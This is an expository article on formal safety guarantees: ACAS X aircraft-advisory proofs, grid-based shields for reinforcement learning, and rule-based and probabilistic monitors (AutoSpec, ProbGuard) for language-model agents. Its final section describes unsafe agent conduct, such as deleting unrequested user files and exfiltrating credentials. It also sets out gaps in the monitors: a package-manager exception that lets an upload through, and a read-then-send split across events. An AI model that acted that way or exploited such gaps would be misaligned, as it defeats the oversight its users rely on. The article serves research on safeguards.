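The 2015 result does not mean that the other 97.7 per cent of advisories were safe, because that figure includes states in which no advisory passed. It also does not mean that 2.3 per cent of advisories in flight would be dangerous, because the designers placed the listed states closer together where encounters are more dangerous, and the count, like the indoor robot's certified volume, ignores how often each state occurs. The percentage also depends heavily on which states are included. The third row covers only states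 in which the previous output was "clear of conflict", so a similar number of counterexamples makes up a larger share.

The ACAS X engineers considered most of these billions of cases false alarms. The system often begins with a mild advisory on purpose and strengthens it only if the danger grows. A mild advisory can fail a test that assumes the pilot will follow it forever, even though ACAS X would change it in time. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe.

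The test for whether a state is safeable starts with the lowest and highest paths the aircraft could take before a second advisory takes effect. For an advisory to climb, it extends the lowest path with the strongest climb and the highest path with the strongest descent. The state is safeable if either combination avoids the cylinder. This test is still cautious, because it requires one fixed second advisory to work for every path the pilot might take, while ACAS X can choose the second advisory based on the path the pilot actually takes.

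Even under this more lenient test, between 11 and 14 billion states had no advisory that passed. Some of these states must be unrecoverable, such as those where two aircraft are at the same height and too close to manoeuvre. Others may be recoverable, because the researchers proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety but not that they are necessary.

### Advisories that created the danger

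In one counterexample from 2015, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate. If both continue, they pass through the same height after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart. By the time the horizontal distance has fallen to 500 feet, the pilot's aircraft is over 700 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory was "do not climb". A pilot who obeys it levels off, and the intruder descends to within 67 feet of the aircraft's height as the two meet.

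Jeannin and colleagues traced this failure mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the ACAS X team began to improve them. The team had independently found a similar case through simulation, but simulations sample a limited number of encounters, whereas the formula could be applied to every listed state.

Another case, from 2016, fails even when later corrections are allowed. The aircraft are 1,500 feet apart and closing at only 90 feet per second. The pilot is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, while the intruder, 300 feet higher, is descending at 3,000. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. But the strongest advisory available calls for a descent of 2,500 feet per minute, still slower than the intruder's, and the slow approach keeps the aircraft within horizontal range for about 7 seconds. Telling the pilot at the start not to descend, or to climb,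 would have left a way to avoid the intruder.

The 2016 comparison took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each. It was feasible only because the formula replaced checking infinitely many possible futures for each state with some arithmetic. The comparison tested only the listed states, so it does not prove that ACAS X is safe between them. Interpolation can give the best score to an advisory that is not the best at any of the surrounding entries. The formula applies to these intermediate states too, but to prove safety there, somebody would have to work out which advisory ACAS X issues in every part of each gap.

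Jeannin and colleagues suggested using the region to control the system as well as to test it. The designers could penalise unsafe advisories when they compute the table, or lower their scores in flight. They could also check the final advisory and replace it if it falls outside the region, which would make the formula a shield. The formula would then also cover states between the table's entries, provided a safe advisory was available.

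### Intruders that manoeuvre

The assumption that the intruder flies in a straight line is a serious weakness, because its pilot may also manoeuvre to avoid a collision. Cleaveland and colleagues replaced it with a *hybrid game*, in which the pilot and the intruder make independent decisions about continuous motion. The pilot wins if the aircraft never have a near collision. They proved that the pilot has a winning strategy against every sequence of moves the intruder is allowed to make. The game treats the intruder as an opponent because two pilots can easily choose manoeuvres that interfere with each other, even if neither wants to collide.

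Suppose the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to c, in either direction and any number of times. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the pilot has to allow for the worst case. The winning strategy is to accelerate at a + c instead of a. Even if the intruder accelerates at its limit in the same direction, the aircraft separate with a relative acceleration of at least a. The region's formula uses only relative heights and speeds, so it stays the same.

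This works only if the pilot's aircraft can accelerate at a + c or more. The version that allows later corrections also needs an upper limit on the pilot's response, because the second advisory may reverse the first. To keep the relative acceleration between a and this upper limit, b, whatever the intruder does, the pilot has to stay between a + c and b − c. There is room between those values only if

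b > a + 2c.

With the usual values of g/4 for a and g/2 for b, the intruder's acceleration must stay below g/8. ACAS X expects pilots to respond to an ordinary advisory at g/4, so an intruder following its own advisory could exceed this limit. A higher value of b would allow the intruder to accelerate more, but it would also widen the range of paths that the second advisory has to handle.

In a separate model, the intruder can change the closing speed by turning or altering its own speed, so the advisory must be safe at every closing speed from zero to a fixed maximum. In the worked encounter, raising the maximum from 800 to 1,000 feet per second increases the distance needed for an immediate climb from about 4,940 to 6,050 feet. This model does not include an intruder that turns round and chases the other aircraft, and it does not combine horizontal manoeuvres with vertical ones or with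 later corrections.

The guarantee also changed. The earlier theorem showed that every compliant response was safe, while the game shows only that a safe response exists, and the pilot has to find it. A pilot who accelerates at only g/4 has complied with the advisory as ACAS X defines it, but may still fail to get away from an intruder that climbs at the same time. In the simplest game, the winning strategy has the pilot keep accelerating upwards at c after reaching the advised rate, in case the intruder does the same, which no real aircraft could do for long. The later models add an upper limit on vertical speed, but they assume that the pilot learns at once when the relative speed is about to leave the permitted range.

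### The cost of the proofs

The formula is quick to evaluate, but proving it correct took hundreds of hours of human work, according to an estimate in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022). Much of the effort went into algebra. A general algorithm can remove quantifiers, but its running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, and the ACAS X proofs had 18. The ACAS X researchers therefore constructed the quantifier-free formula by hand and proved it equivalent to the original.

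Allowing for more behaviour made the proofs longer. Cleaveland and colleagues needed 196 proof commands for the basic game with an intruder that manoeuvres vertically, and KeYmaera X checked them in 35 seconds. The version with later corrections needed 2,782 commands and over 23 minutes. People had to supply the winning strategies and break the algebra into pieces that the software could handle.

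Kheterpal and colleagues automated the step that removes the quantifier. Seen from the side, the cylinder is a rectangle, and as it moves along a path, its corners trace most of the boundary of the unsafe area. Their program uses the slope of the path to find which two corners trace the boundary at each point. It then adds the parts of the rectangle that stick out where the path changes direction, such as at the bottom of a dip. For an ACAS X climb, the program produced the formula in 0.57 seconds with every constant left as a letter.

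The general algorithm took 1.1 seconds on the same example, so the ACAS X result alone is weak evidence for the new method. People had also already removed the time variable from the path used in that example. The advantage was much clearer for a drone making a turn, where the new method took 45 seconds and the general algorithm gave no answer after more than eight hours. The program does not yet produce a proof that a theorem prover can check, and people still have to show that the chosen path covers every compliant response.

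Jeannin and colleagues proved the safety theorem using the formula with quantifiers, which is easier to reason about, and then had to transfer the result to the quantifier-free version, which a computer can evaluate quickly. The two formulas are equivalent only under conditions such as a positive acceleration, so replacing one with the other inside the loop meant proving again that those conditions held there. This took more than 200 proof commands. Prebet and Platzer reduced that to 16 with a method that automatically finds what must be true where the formulas are swapped.

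Their method relies on *refinement*. If everything a modified system can do was already possible in the original, a safety proof for the original also covers the modified system. This suits changes that restrict a system or rewrite one of its tests. Refinement alone can't justify a change that adds new behaviour, such as allowing a previously steady intruder to manoeuvre, which still needs new proof work.

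### Sensor error, non-compliance and other gaps

The theorem applies to the true positions and speeds of the aircraft, but ACAS X has only estimates from its sensors. In the worked encounter, the aircraft ends its climb at 25 feet per second, so if the intruder is 25 feet higher than measured, the pilot needs another second and another 800 feet of horizontal distance. Engineers could allow for a known maximum error by making the cylinder larger. For example, if the relative height is never wrong by more than 50 feet, using 150 feet instead of 100 in the formula preserves the true 100-foot margin. Errors in speed and distance would need separate allowances, and the proof does not cover errors larger than the assumed maximum.

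It also gives no guarantee for a pilot who responds too slowly, too weakly or not at all. Pilots may have reason to disregard an advisory. Jeannin and colleagues attribute the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, to conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control. A better formula for choosing advisories would not help a pilot who follows a controller's contrary instruction.

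The remaining gaps concern the other aircraft. The proofs cover one intruder at a time and exclude the special advisory that ACAS X can issue when there are several. The games extend the guarantee only to intruders within the assumed limits on acceleration and closing speed. Some limit is unavoidable, because no strategy can guarantee an escape from an intruder more manoeuvrable than the pilot's own aircraft. It has to be set using knowledge of the aircraft that pilots are likely to meet.

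## A bouncing ball: cutting a continuous space into finitely many cells

For many systems, nobody has found a safety formula like the one for aircraft advisories. Researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark test a different approach on a bouncing ball, which is already a hard case. A computer cuts the continuous space of states into finitely many cells and works out which actions are safe in each.

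In the bouncing-ball game, a player has to keep a ball bouncing. The ball starts at rest, 7 to 10 metres above the floor, and loses a random 3 to 15 per cent of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds the player may hit it downwards with a hammer, which makes it bounce higher. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up and not falling faster than 4 metres per second. The player fails if the ball is at the floor with a speed of 1 metre per second or less. The player loses one point per hit, so a good player hits as rarely as possible.

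The state consists of two numbers, height and velocity. The failure set is easy to describe, but the doomed states, from which failure is unavoidable, are not. The player can never again hit a ball that can no longer rise to 4 metres, although one dropped from 3.9 metres may bounce more than 70 times before it stops. For higher balls, timing matters. A ball rising to a peak of 5 metres gains enough energy to climb 2 metres higher if the player hits it as it passes 4 metres, but only about 0.8 metres higher if the player hits it at the peak. A ball that peaks at 4.01 metres spends 0.09 seconds above 4 metres, so it can rise past that height and fall back between two of the player's decisions.

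The method began in Brorholt's master's thesis, *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (2022). Brorholt tried to derive a formula for where the ball could be after 0.1 seconds. This worked while the ball was in the air, but when it might also hit the floor, a computer algebra program produced intermediate equations hundreds of lines long and no usable answer.

### Why penalties were not enough

A common approach is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns the game by trial and error and receives a penalty whenever the ball stops. Brorholt trained players with three different penalties and tested them in 120-second runs, with a new ball after each failure. The ranges in the table cover different lengths of training.

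| Training | Failures per run | Hits per run |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 points | About 5.06 | Almost none |
| Penalty of 100 points | 0.054 to 0.077 | 40 to 42 |
| Penalty of 1,000 points | 0.006 to 0.012 | 40 to 42 |
| With a shield | None | 37 to 38 |

With a penalty of 10 points, the program learned to leave the ball alone and lost about 50 points per run. Keeping the ball going with 37 hits would have lost fewer points, so the penalty was large enough to make safety worthwhile, but the program did not find this strategy. Brorholt suggests that the learning algorithm may have given too much weight to short-term losses. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the ball still stopped about once every three to six hours of play.

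A penalty changes a strategy's average score, which the program has to estimate from the runs it has tried. At the lowest failure rate in the table, about 994 runs in 1,000 contain no failure, so most runs give no reason to prefer a completely safe strategy to a nearly safe one. Raising the penalty makes each failure count for more but doesn't make failures more likely to occur in training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) also reports that a player trained with a penalty of 1,000 points still had an unsafe strategy.

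### The grid and the game

A shield blocks dangerous actions, so the player does not have to learn to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues developed shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. These shields forbid an action only when allowing it could lead to a violation (*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). However, Kim, Corsi and colleagues note in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the 2018 method does not handle continuous states. They add that a simple list of if/else conditions does, but it can only reject an action or replace it with a fixed default, which may not exist.

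The Aalborg group deals with continuous states by laying a grid over them. The ball's height and velocity span a plane, and the grid divides it into small squares, for example 0.02 metres by 0.02 metres per second. For each cell and each action, the computer then finds the cells in which the ball could be at the next decision. The rule is cautious, because a single point is enough:

cell C leads to cell C′ under action a if a can take some state in C to some state in C′.

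The points in a cell spread out as they move, so one cell usually leads to several others. The computer treats this network as a game between a controller and an environment. The controller picks an action, and the environment then picks any cell that action can lead to. The environment wins if the game ever reaches a cell containing a failure state. The environment's choice represents both the random loss of speed at each bounce and the ball's unknown position within its cell. The game does not use probabilities, so a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a likely one.

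To solve the game, the computer first removes every cell that contains a failure state. It then forbids any action that could lead to a removed cell, and removes every cell that has no permitted action left. Removing these cells may make more actions unsafe, so the computer repeats this step until nothing changes. It must stop because there are finitely many cells and each round except the last removes at least one cell or action.

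The result is a *fixed point*, meaning that another round would leave it unchanged. If G is the set of cells without failure states, the remaining set K is the largest one that satisfies

K = G ∩ {C : some action a leads from C only to cells in K}.

The actions still permitted in these cells make up the shield. It is the most permissive shield for that grid, because the procedure forbids an action only when it finds a way for the environment to win.

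### The removal by hand

A toy version of the game needs only five cells, based on how high the ball will rise next. A low ball cannot reach 4 metres. A borderline ball can reach that height, but a hit may be badly timed and add too little energy. The moves below are invented for illustration, and each covers the time from one bounce to the next.

| Cell | A hit can lead to | No hit can lead to |
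|---|---|---|
| High | High | High, medium |
| Medium | High, medium | Medium, borderline |
| Borderline | Medium, low | Borderline, low |
| Low | Low, stopped | Low, stopped |
| Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

The computer begins by removing "stopped", the failure set. Both actions in the low cell can lead there, so it removes the low cell next. The borderline cell then has no safe action either, because the ball may become low whether or not the player hits it. A hit would keep many borderline balls bouncing, but the environment can always choose the bad outcome.

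The medium cell remains, but hitting the ball is the only action permitted there. Doing nothing could lead to the borderline cell, which has been removed, while a hit leads only to cells that remain. Both actions are safe in the high cell. Another round changes nothing, so the finished shield makes the player hit a medium ball and allows either action for a high one.

The indoor robot could run out of permitted moves because its distance rules had no such backward step. Here, every remaining cell has at least one permitted action, and that action leads only to cells that also have one.

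### From safe cells to safe states

The computer has solved a game about cells, but the real ball moves through a continuous space. Brorholt and colleagues prove that if a strategy is safe on the cells, then looking up the cell that contains the ball and taking an action the strategy permits there is safe for the real ball.

Suppose the ball is at a state s in a remaining cell C, and a permitted action takes it to a state s′ in a cell C′. Then C leads to C′ under that action, by the rule about single points. The shield permits an action in C only if every cell that C leads to under it remains, so C′ remains too. The same argument applies at every later decision. Since no remaining cell contains a failure state, the ball never fails.

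This guarantee covers the moments of decision but not the time between them. That is enough for a ball if it stays stopped once it stops, but a vehicle could pass through a narrow obstacle between two decisions.

The theorem also requires the computer to find every possible move between cells, which means following infinitely many points through 0.1 seconds of motion and a possible bounce. For the ball, an algorithm can do this exactly, but it may need doubly exponential time. For systems whose equations include functions such as sine, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

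Brorholt and colleagues therefore use samples. They place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, which makes n² points for the ball. They simulate the ball from each point for 0.1 seconds with the worst possible loss of speed, and record every cell it lands in. If the ball can reach a cell only from points between the samples, that move is not recorded, and the computer may permit an action that leads to a removed cell. The proof then fails at the step from s to s′, because the ball can make a move that is missing from the game.

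### Nineteen minutes against 41 hours

For comparison, Brorholt and colleagues also built a shield with JuliaReach, a program that computes a region certain to contain every state the ball can reach, though it may also include states the ball can't reach. They tested the sampled shields with a player that chose actions at random, since a trained player might rarely go near danger. They ran up to a million episodes for each shield, stopping if they found a failure.

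| Cell width | Cells | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900,000 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | 2 points per dimension | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state judged unsafe |
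| 0.01 | 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

At a width of 0.02, JuliaReach could not show that any safe strategy existed. At 0.01, it took about 130 times as long as sampling with four points and produced largely the same shield, though a slightly more cautious one. Unlike sampling, JuliaReach gives a guarantee for every point in every remaining cell, provided the model of the ball is correct.

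Sampling works well partly because the grid is so cautious. A missed move matters only if none of the moves the computer found already rules out the action. Brorholt compared shields built with 16 and 256 points per cell, and they differed in only 88 of 520,000 cells.

After a million episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 in a million, at 99 per cent confidence. A random player also does not look for gaps in the shield, whereas a trained player has a reason to, because it saves a point each time it avoids a hit. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reports no failures in 10,000 runs of a player trained under a sampled shield. This is more relevant evidence about trained players, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,900 at the same confidence level.

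### Shielding during and after learning

Designers can apply a shield during training, so that the player chooses only among permitted actions from the start. They can also add a shield after training, and it then replaces any forbidden action the player chooses.

The 2023 experiments compared shielding during learning with adding the shield afterwards in a cruise-control task, where a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. With the shield in place during learning, the average cost was 6,912. Adding it afterwards gave a cost of 11,371 when the shield picked replacement actions at random. Choosing the replacements to minimise cost reduced this only to 10,768.

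Adding a shield after training can make a player less efficient. In the ball example, players trained under the shield needed about 37 hits per run, but those given it afterwards needed between 62 and 69. The shield intervened in only 3 to 6 per cent of decisions, but Brorholt thinks those interventions probably accounted for most of the hits. The shield forces a hit only when waiting has become unsafe, which is often a poor moment to add energy to the ball. A player that left every hit to the shield needed 69.

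A shield can also exclude low-cost strategies that are only slightly risky. In the random walk, another of Brorholt's games, a player must cover a distance before time runs out, and moving fast usually costs more than moving slowly. Players trained without a shield and with a penalty of only 10 points often achieved lower costs than shielded ones, but they ran out of time in 1 to 10 per cent of runs. Part of the difference may come from the shield's coarse grid, which forbade some slow moves that were safe.

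### What the grid costs

The list grows with every extra state variable, even when a computer writes it. In the cruise-control model, which has three variables, halving the cell width raised the number of cells from about 190,000 to 1.5 million. *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2025) describes building controllers this way as infeasible for systems with many dimensions.

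Arranging the cells more cleverly can help only up to a point. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) treats an abstraction as lossy compression and derives a lower limit on the number of cells needed for a given average error. For a system with n state variables, halving the typical error multiplies this limit by 2ⁿ. The result concerns how closely the cells follow the movements of an uncontrolled system. A shield may need fewer cells, because it has to be accurate only near the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

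Using fewer, larger cells makes the shield too cautious. Suppose we merge the medium and borderline cells in the toy game. Some balls in the merged cell can become low even after a hit, so the computer removes the whole cell. Doing nothing with a high ball could then lead to a removed cell, so the player has to hit every time. If we merge the high cell with the other two, no cells remain, and the computer can't find a safe strategy even though the ball and the hammer haven't changed.

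The same thing happened in the random walk. A player who always moves fast is certain to win, but grids of 144 and 576 cells left no permitted action at the start. A grid of 3,600 cells left at least one. More careful sampling can also leave no safe action. For an industrial voltage converter, a grid of about 310,000 cells with two sample points per dimension produced a shield that passed a million random tests. With three points per dimension, the computation found more possible moves and classified the starting state as unsafe.

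Much of this caution comes from sequences of moves that no real ball could make. For example, balls from one cell may always land in the left part of a second cell, while only balls at the second cell's right edge can reach a third. The game still allows the environment to move from the first cell to the second and then to the third. *S³* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) reduces such errors by shifting the boundaries between cells, without adding cells or losing any real move. The method requires a known controller, so it is better suited to analysing a finished system than to shielding one that is still learning.

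Designers can use fewer cells by leaving variables out of the grid, but this can make the shield unsound. Uppaal Coshy, the tool that Brorholt and colleagues released in 2025, gives each omitted variable a fixed value in its simulations. This is harmless for the clock that times the player's decisions, because it is always at zero when the player acts. But if the ball slowly lost air and the designer left out its pressure, the tool would simulate only a fully inflated ball, and the shield might let the player wait too long before hitting a soft ball.

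The edge of the grid raises a similar problem, since a fast ball can leave any range of heights and velocities the designer chooses. Uppaal Coshy can treat leaving the grid as safe or unsafe. If leaving is treated as unsafe, the shield also forbids hitting a ball that is already very fast, although such a ball is in no danger of stopping. If leaving is treated as safe, the designer needs a reason to believe that nothing outside the grid is dangerous.

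### Coordinates that suit the motion

A rectangular grid often fits a system's motion poorly. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles an obstacle at a constant distance and therefore never hits it. On a grid of 16 squares, the computer first removes the cells that touch the obstacle. Some points in the neighbouring cells move into those squares, so it removes the neighbouring cells too, and this continues until no cell is left. If the coordinates are instead the angle and the distance from the centre, each cell is part of a ring. The point never leaves its ring, so the computer removes only the cells that touch the obstacle.

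For the ball, they replaced height with mechanical energy, which for a ball of mass 1 is

E = 9.81p + v²/2,

where p is height and v is velocity. Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air and changes only when it bounces or the player hits it. With energy and velocity as coordinates, 650 cells were enough, compared with 520,000 on the original grid. The computation took 1.3 seconds. The paper compares this with 19 minutes, which appears to be the earlier time for 3.6 million cells. Compared with the roughly two minutes that the grid of 900,000 cells took, the speed-up is about a hundredfold.

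Choosing the coordinates takes some care. Energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling, and every cell in a grid based on those two was marked unsafe. For a pole balancing on a moving cart, the researchers knew of no useful quantity that stays constant. They ran three rounds of removal on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the emerging boundary, and used the distance from that curve as a new coordinate. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400.

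### Merging cells into a decision tree

A shield with a million entries may not fit on the small computer inside a machine. The shield often permits the same actions in neighbouring cells, so Uppaal Coshy includes an algorithm that merges such cells into larger rectangles. It stores the result as a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the velocity is below a certain value.

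| Model | Cells | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 |

Merging doesn't change which actions the shield permits, so it saves memory without making the shield less cautious. The computer still has to solve the game on the full grid first, which took 218 seconds for the ball, and merging took another 53. Half of the ball's cells represented a ball that had already stopped, which made part of the reduction easy. Merging works better still when combined with energy coordinates, where it reduced the ball's 1,300 cells, including those for a stopped ball, to 79 regions.

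The tool is part of Uppaal, a toolkit for modelling and checking systems that change over time. Uppaal's *Academic Licenses* page lists a second version of Coshy from May 2026, which is free only for academic use.

### A complete list, over cells

Abstraction makes enumeration possible again because a list of cells, unlike a list of exact states, covers the ball's whole space within the chosen bounds. The designer supplies a model and a failure set, and the computer fills in the permitted actions. Some cells may contain both safe and unsafe states, as in the braking car's grid, and the removal procedure always treats these cells as unsafe. The shield's only errors are therefore false positives, provided the computer has found every possible move.

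The planner in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* uses the same principle for a factory robot that carries workpieces on a conveyor belt. The cells are combinations of facts, such as where the robot is and whether its battery is low, instead of ranges of numbers. The designer writes one rule, that the belt must be off whenever the robot is in the corridor or at the charger. The planner then produces instructions for all 32 combinations in 2 to 3 seconds. A larger model with 2,688 combinations took about 75 seconds.

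Such a list protects the agent only if the agent looks up the right entry. The factory robot needs a separate program to translate its sensor readings into facts, and a mistake in that translation can lead to the wrong instruction. For the ball, an error of 3 centimetres is wider than a cell on the 0.02 grid. The shield could allow for this by permitting only actions that are safe in every cell where the ball might be, but near the boundary those cells may have no safe action in common.

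## Language-model agents: rules over a few true-or-false facts

Facts like those in the factory robot's planner also suit an agent built on a language model, whose actions are mostly text and have no height or velocity to lay a grid over. The designer picks n yes-or-no questions, such as "is this file outside the project?", and a program answers them for each event in the agent's run. Each question is a *predicate*, and *predicate abstraction* keeps only the answers. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, write the abstract state of a concrete state v as

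s(v) = (φ₁(v), φ₂(v), …, φₙ(v)),

where each φ is a predicate, equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are at most 2ⁿ such combinations of answers, however many different commands the agent could write. Three predicates give eight, and ten give 1,024.

### Three questions about a deletion

Suppose the designer of a coding agent asks three questions about every command:

- Does it delete files?
- Are any of those files outside the project?
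- Did the user name the files?

A single rule blocks the command if the answers are yes, yes and no. It stops an agent from deleting a folder in the user's home directory on its own initiative, whichever command the agent uses, as long as the program that answers the questions detects the deletion.

Suppose the user asks the agent to free some disk space. In one run, the agent deletes a folder of compiled files, which the next build will recreate. In another, it deletes a folder of laboratory measurements that exist nowhere else. Both folders are inside the project and the user named neither, so the answers in both runs are yes, no and no, and the rule allows both deletions. Rewriting the rule cannot help. A rule over these answers is a choice of which of the eight abstract states to block, and both deletions are in the same state, so all 2⁸ = 256 possible rules treat them alike.

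A fourth question, "can the agent restore the files?", separates the two runs and doubles the number of states to 16. Other pairs will still get the same answers, such as two restorable folders when a colleague's program is reading only one of them.

The bouncing ball's grid also had cells that mixed safe and unsafe states, but the computer had a model of the ball and could treat every mixed cell as unsafe. Nobody has a comparable model of everything a command might destroy. Blocking every doubtful combination would also be impractical, because blocking "yes, no, no" would stop every clean-up whose files the user had not listed.

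### Beliefs on board a satellite

Engineers were replacing sensor readings with facts before language models could act as agents. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2013) did this for satellites that choose their own manoeuvres. One program turned continuous readings, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into beliefs, such as "a thruster is broken". Another program made decisions using only those beliefs. A *model checker*, which explores every possible run of a finite system, could then try every combination of beliefs. It found cases that simulation and testing had missed, such as a report of a broken thruster arriving after the satellite had already abandoned its manoeuvre.

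With no thruster faults, the checker explored 33 states in 10 seconds, but when any of three thrusters could break, a similar check took 79 minutes and covered 16,609 states. The researchers also wanted to show that a satellite would repair a fault and still reach its position, but they could show this only when faults were limited to one thruster.

These proofs show only that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. Extending them to the real satellite requires separate evidence that the agent's beliefs are true. The proofs also depend on decision-making code that the checker can explore exhaustively. A language model can't be checked this way, so later systems learn from records of what the agent did.

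### AutoSpec: revising a rule from labelled runs

Rules that experts write for an agent become outdated as its model and tools change. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises such rules automatically, using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Each rule checks one event at a time, and the system classifies a run as unsafe if any rule matches any of its events.

AutoSpec first applies the current rules to the labelled runs and collects the errors. It then uses *inductive logic programming*, a method that searches for a simple logical rule that fits a set of examples, to look for the smallest combination of predicates that holds in the unsafe runs the rules missed but not in the safe runs they blocked. AutoSpec uses those predicates to propose edits, such as adding an exception, dropping a condition or adding a separate rule. It tests each proposal on all the labelled runs,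 keeps the best one and repeats the process until no proposal improves the score or it reaches a preset limit.

In the paper's illustration, an agent starts with one rule and has 10 unsafe and 15 safe runs:

*Before:* block any network call.

Nine of the wrongly blocked runs are harmless scripts from package managers, the programs that download and install other software, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. The rule also misses a script that sends stolen credentials through another program, which the network-call predicate does not detect. AutoSpec adds a second condition to catch it:

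*After:* block a network call unless it comes from a package manager; also block any event that reads credentials and contacts an outside host.

A person can read this rule and look for gaps. For example, a malicious package could upload the project's source code during installation, because the exception covers the network call and the upload involves no credentials. If no labelled run contains such a package, the exception still fits every labelled run. The rule could also miss an agent that reads a password in one event and sends it in the next, because neither event need satisfy both parts of the second condition. Ma and colleagues note that a predicate can include history, but somebody has to write such a predicate, for example one that is true if the agent has read credentials earlier in the run.

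Tests of AutoSpec used 191 runs of agents executing code and 100 runs of simulated household robots. Nearly half the coding runs that the experts' original rules flagged were safe. The original rules for the robots flagged no safe runs but missed 35 of the 52 unsafe ones.

The main results use the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged runs that are unsafe) and recall R (the share of unsafe runs that the rules flag) as 2PR/(P + R). AutoSpec scored 0.98 for code and 0.93 for robots. A second test, in which it learned from 70 per cent of the runs and classified the rest, is a better guide to future performance. It scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots in that test. The coding rules raised no false alarms but missed about one unsafe run in 12. The robot rules missed one unsafe run in nine, and a fifth of the runs they flagged were safe.

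Even the coding result may be optimistic. The unsafe runs came from an established benchmark, but a language model generated the safe ones from prompts designed to avoid triggering the security predicates. Those predicates therefore separate the two groups more easily than they would in ordinary work. The coding runs also contain only about 270 events, while AutoSpec's libraries contain 16 to 24 predicates, and even 16 allow 65,536 combinations of answers. For most combinations, how the rules classify an event therefore depends on the method's bias toward simple rules, not on any example.

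### ProbGuard: predicting a violation

AutoSpec's rules apply to what the agent is doing now, whereas ProbGuard, a system by Wang and colleagues, estimates whether the agent will stay safe later in the run. ProbGuard records how often an agent moves between each pair of abstract states and uses these frequencies to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. During a new run, it calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

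One of its examples is a household robot that may spend at most 10 minutes outside the kitchen if the stove is on. Here is a small chain with invented numbers. When the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, it finishes safely with probability 0.8 and leaves the kitchen with probability 0.2. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.5 and stays away too long with probability 0.5. Let x be the chance of an eventual violation when the robot is in the kitchen, and y the chance when it has just left. Then

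x = 0.2y and y = 0.5 + 0.5x.

Substituting gives y = 0.5 + 0.1y, so y = 5/9 and x = 1/9. The probability of staying safe is about 0.89 in the kitchen and 0.44 outside. With a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen. With a threshold of 0.9, it intervenes as soon as the stove is on. With a threshold of 0.3, it gives no warning before the violation.

A move that never appeared in training would otherwise have a probability of zero, so ProbGuard can add one to the count of every move the designer considers possible. If the robot left the kitchen eight times in training and always came back, the estimated chance that it stays away is (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10 per cent.

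Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks in which GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, controlled the robot. ProbGuard either stopped the robot or added a warning to the model's prompt and let it plan again.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
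| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn and plan again | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the robot at the strictest threshold prevented most of the harm, but it also kept the robot from completing most of its tasks. Unsafe runs fell by 38 percentage points and completed tasks by 49, which suggests that more than half of the stopped runs would have finished safely. Warnings were a better trade-off, reducing unsafe runs by 27 points and completed tasks by 12. However, they left more unsafe runs than stopping did, because the model could still act unsafely after a warning.

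ProbGuard needs only a sequence of states, so Wang and colleagues also applied it to Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms in the safe test drives and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, though only 0.01 seconds ahead in one scenario. At 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe scenario, so the longer warning is not evidence of better prediction.

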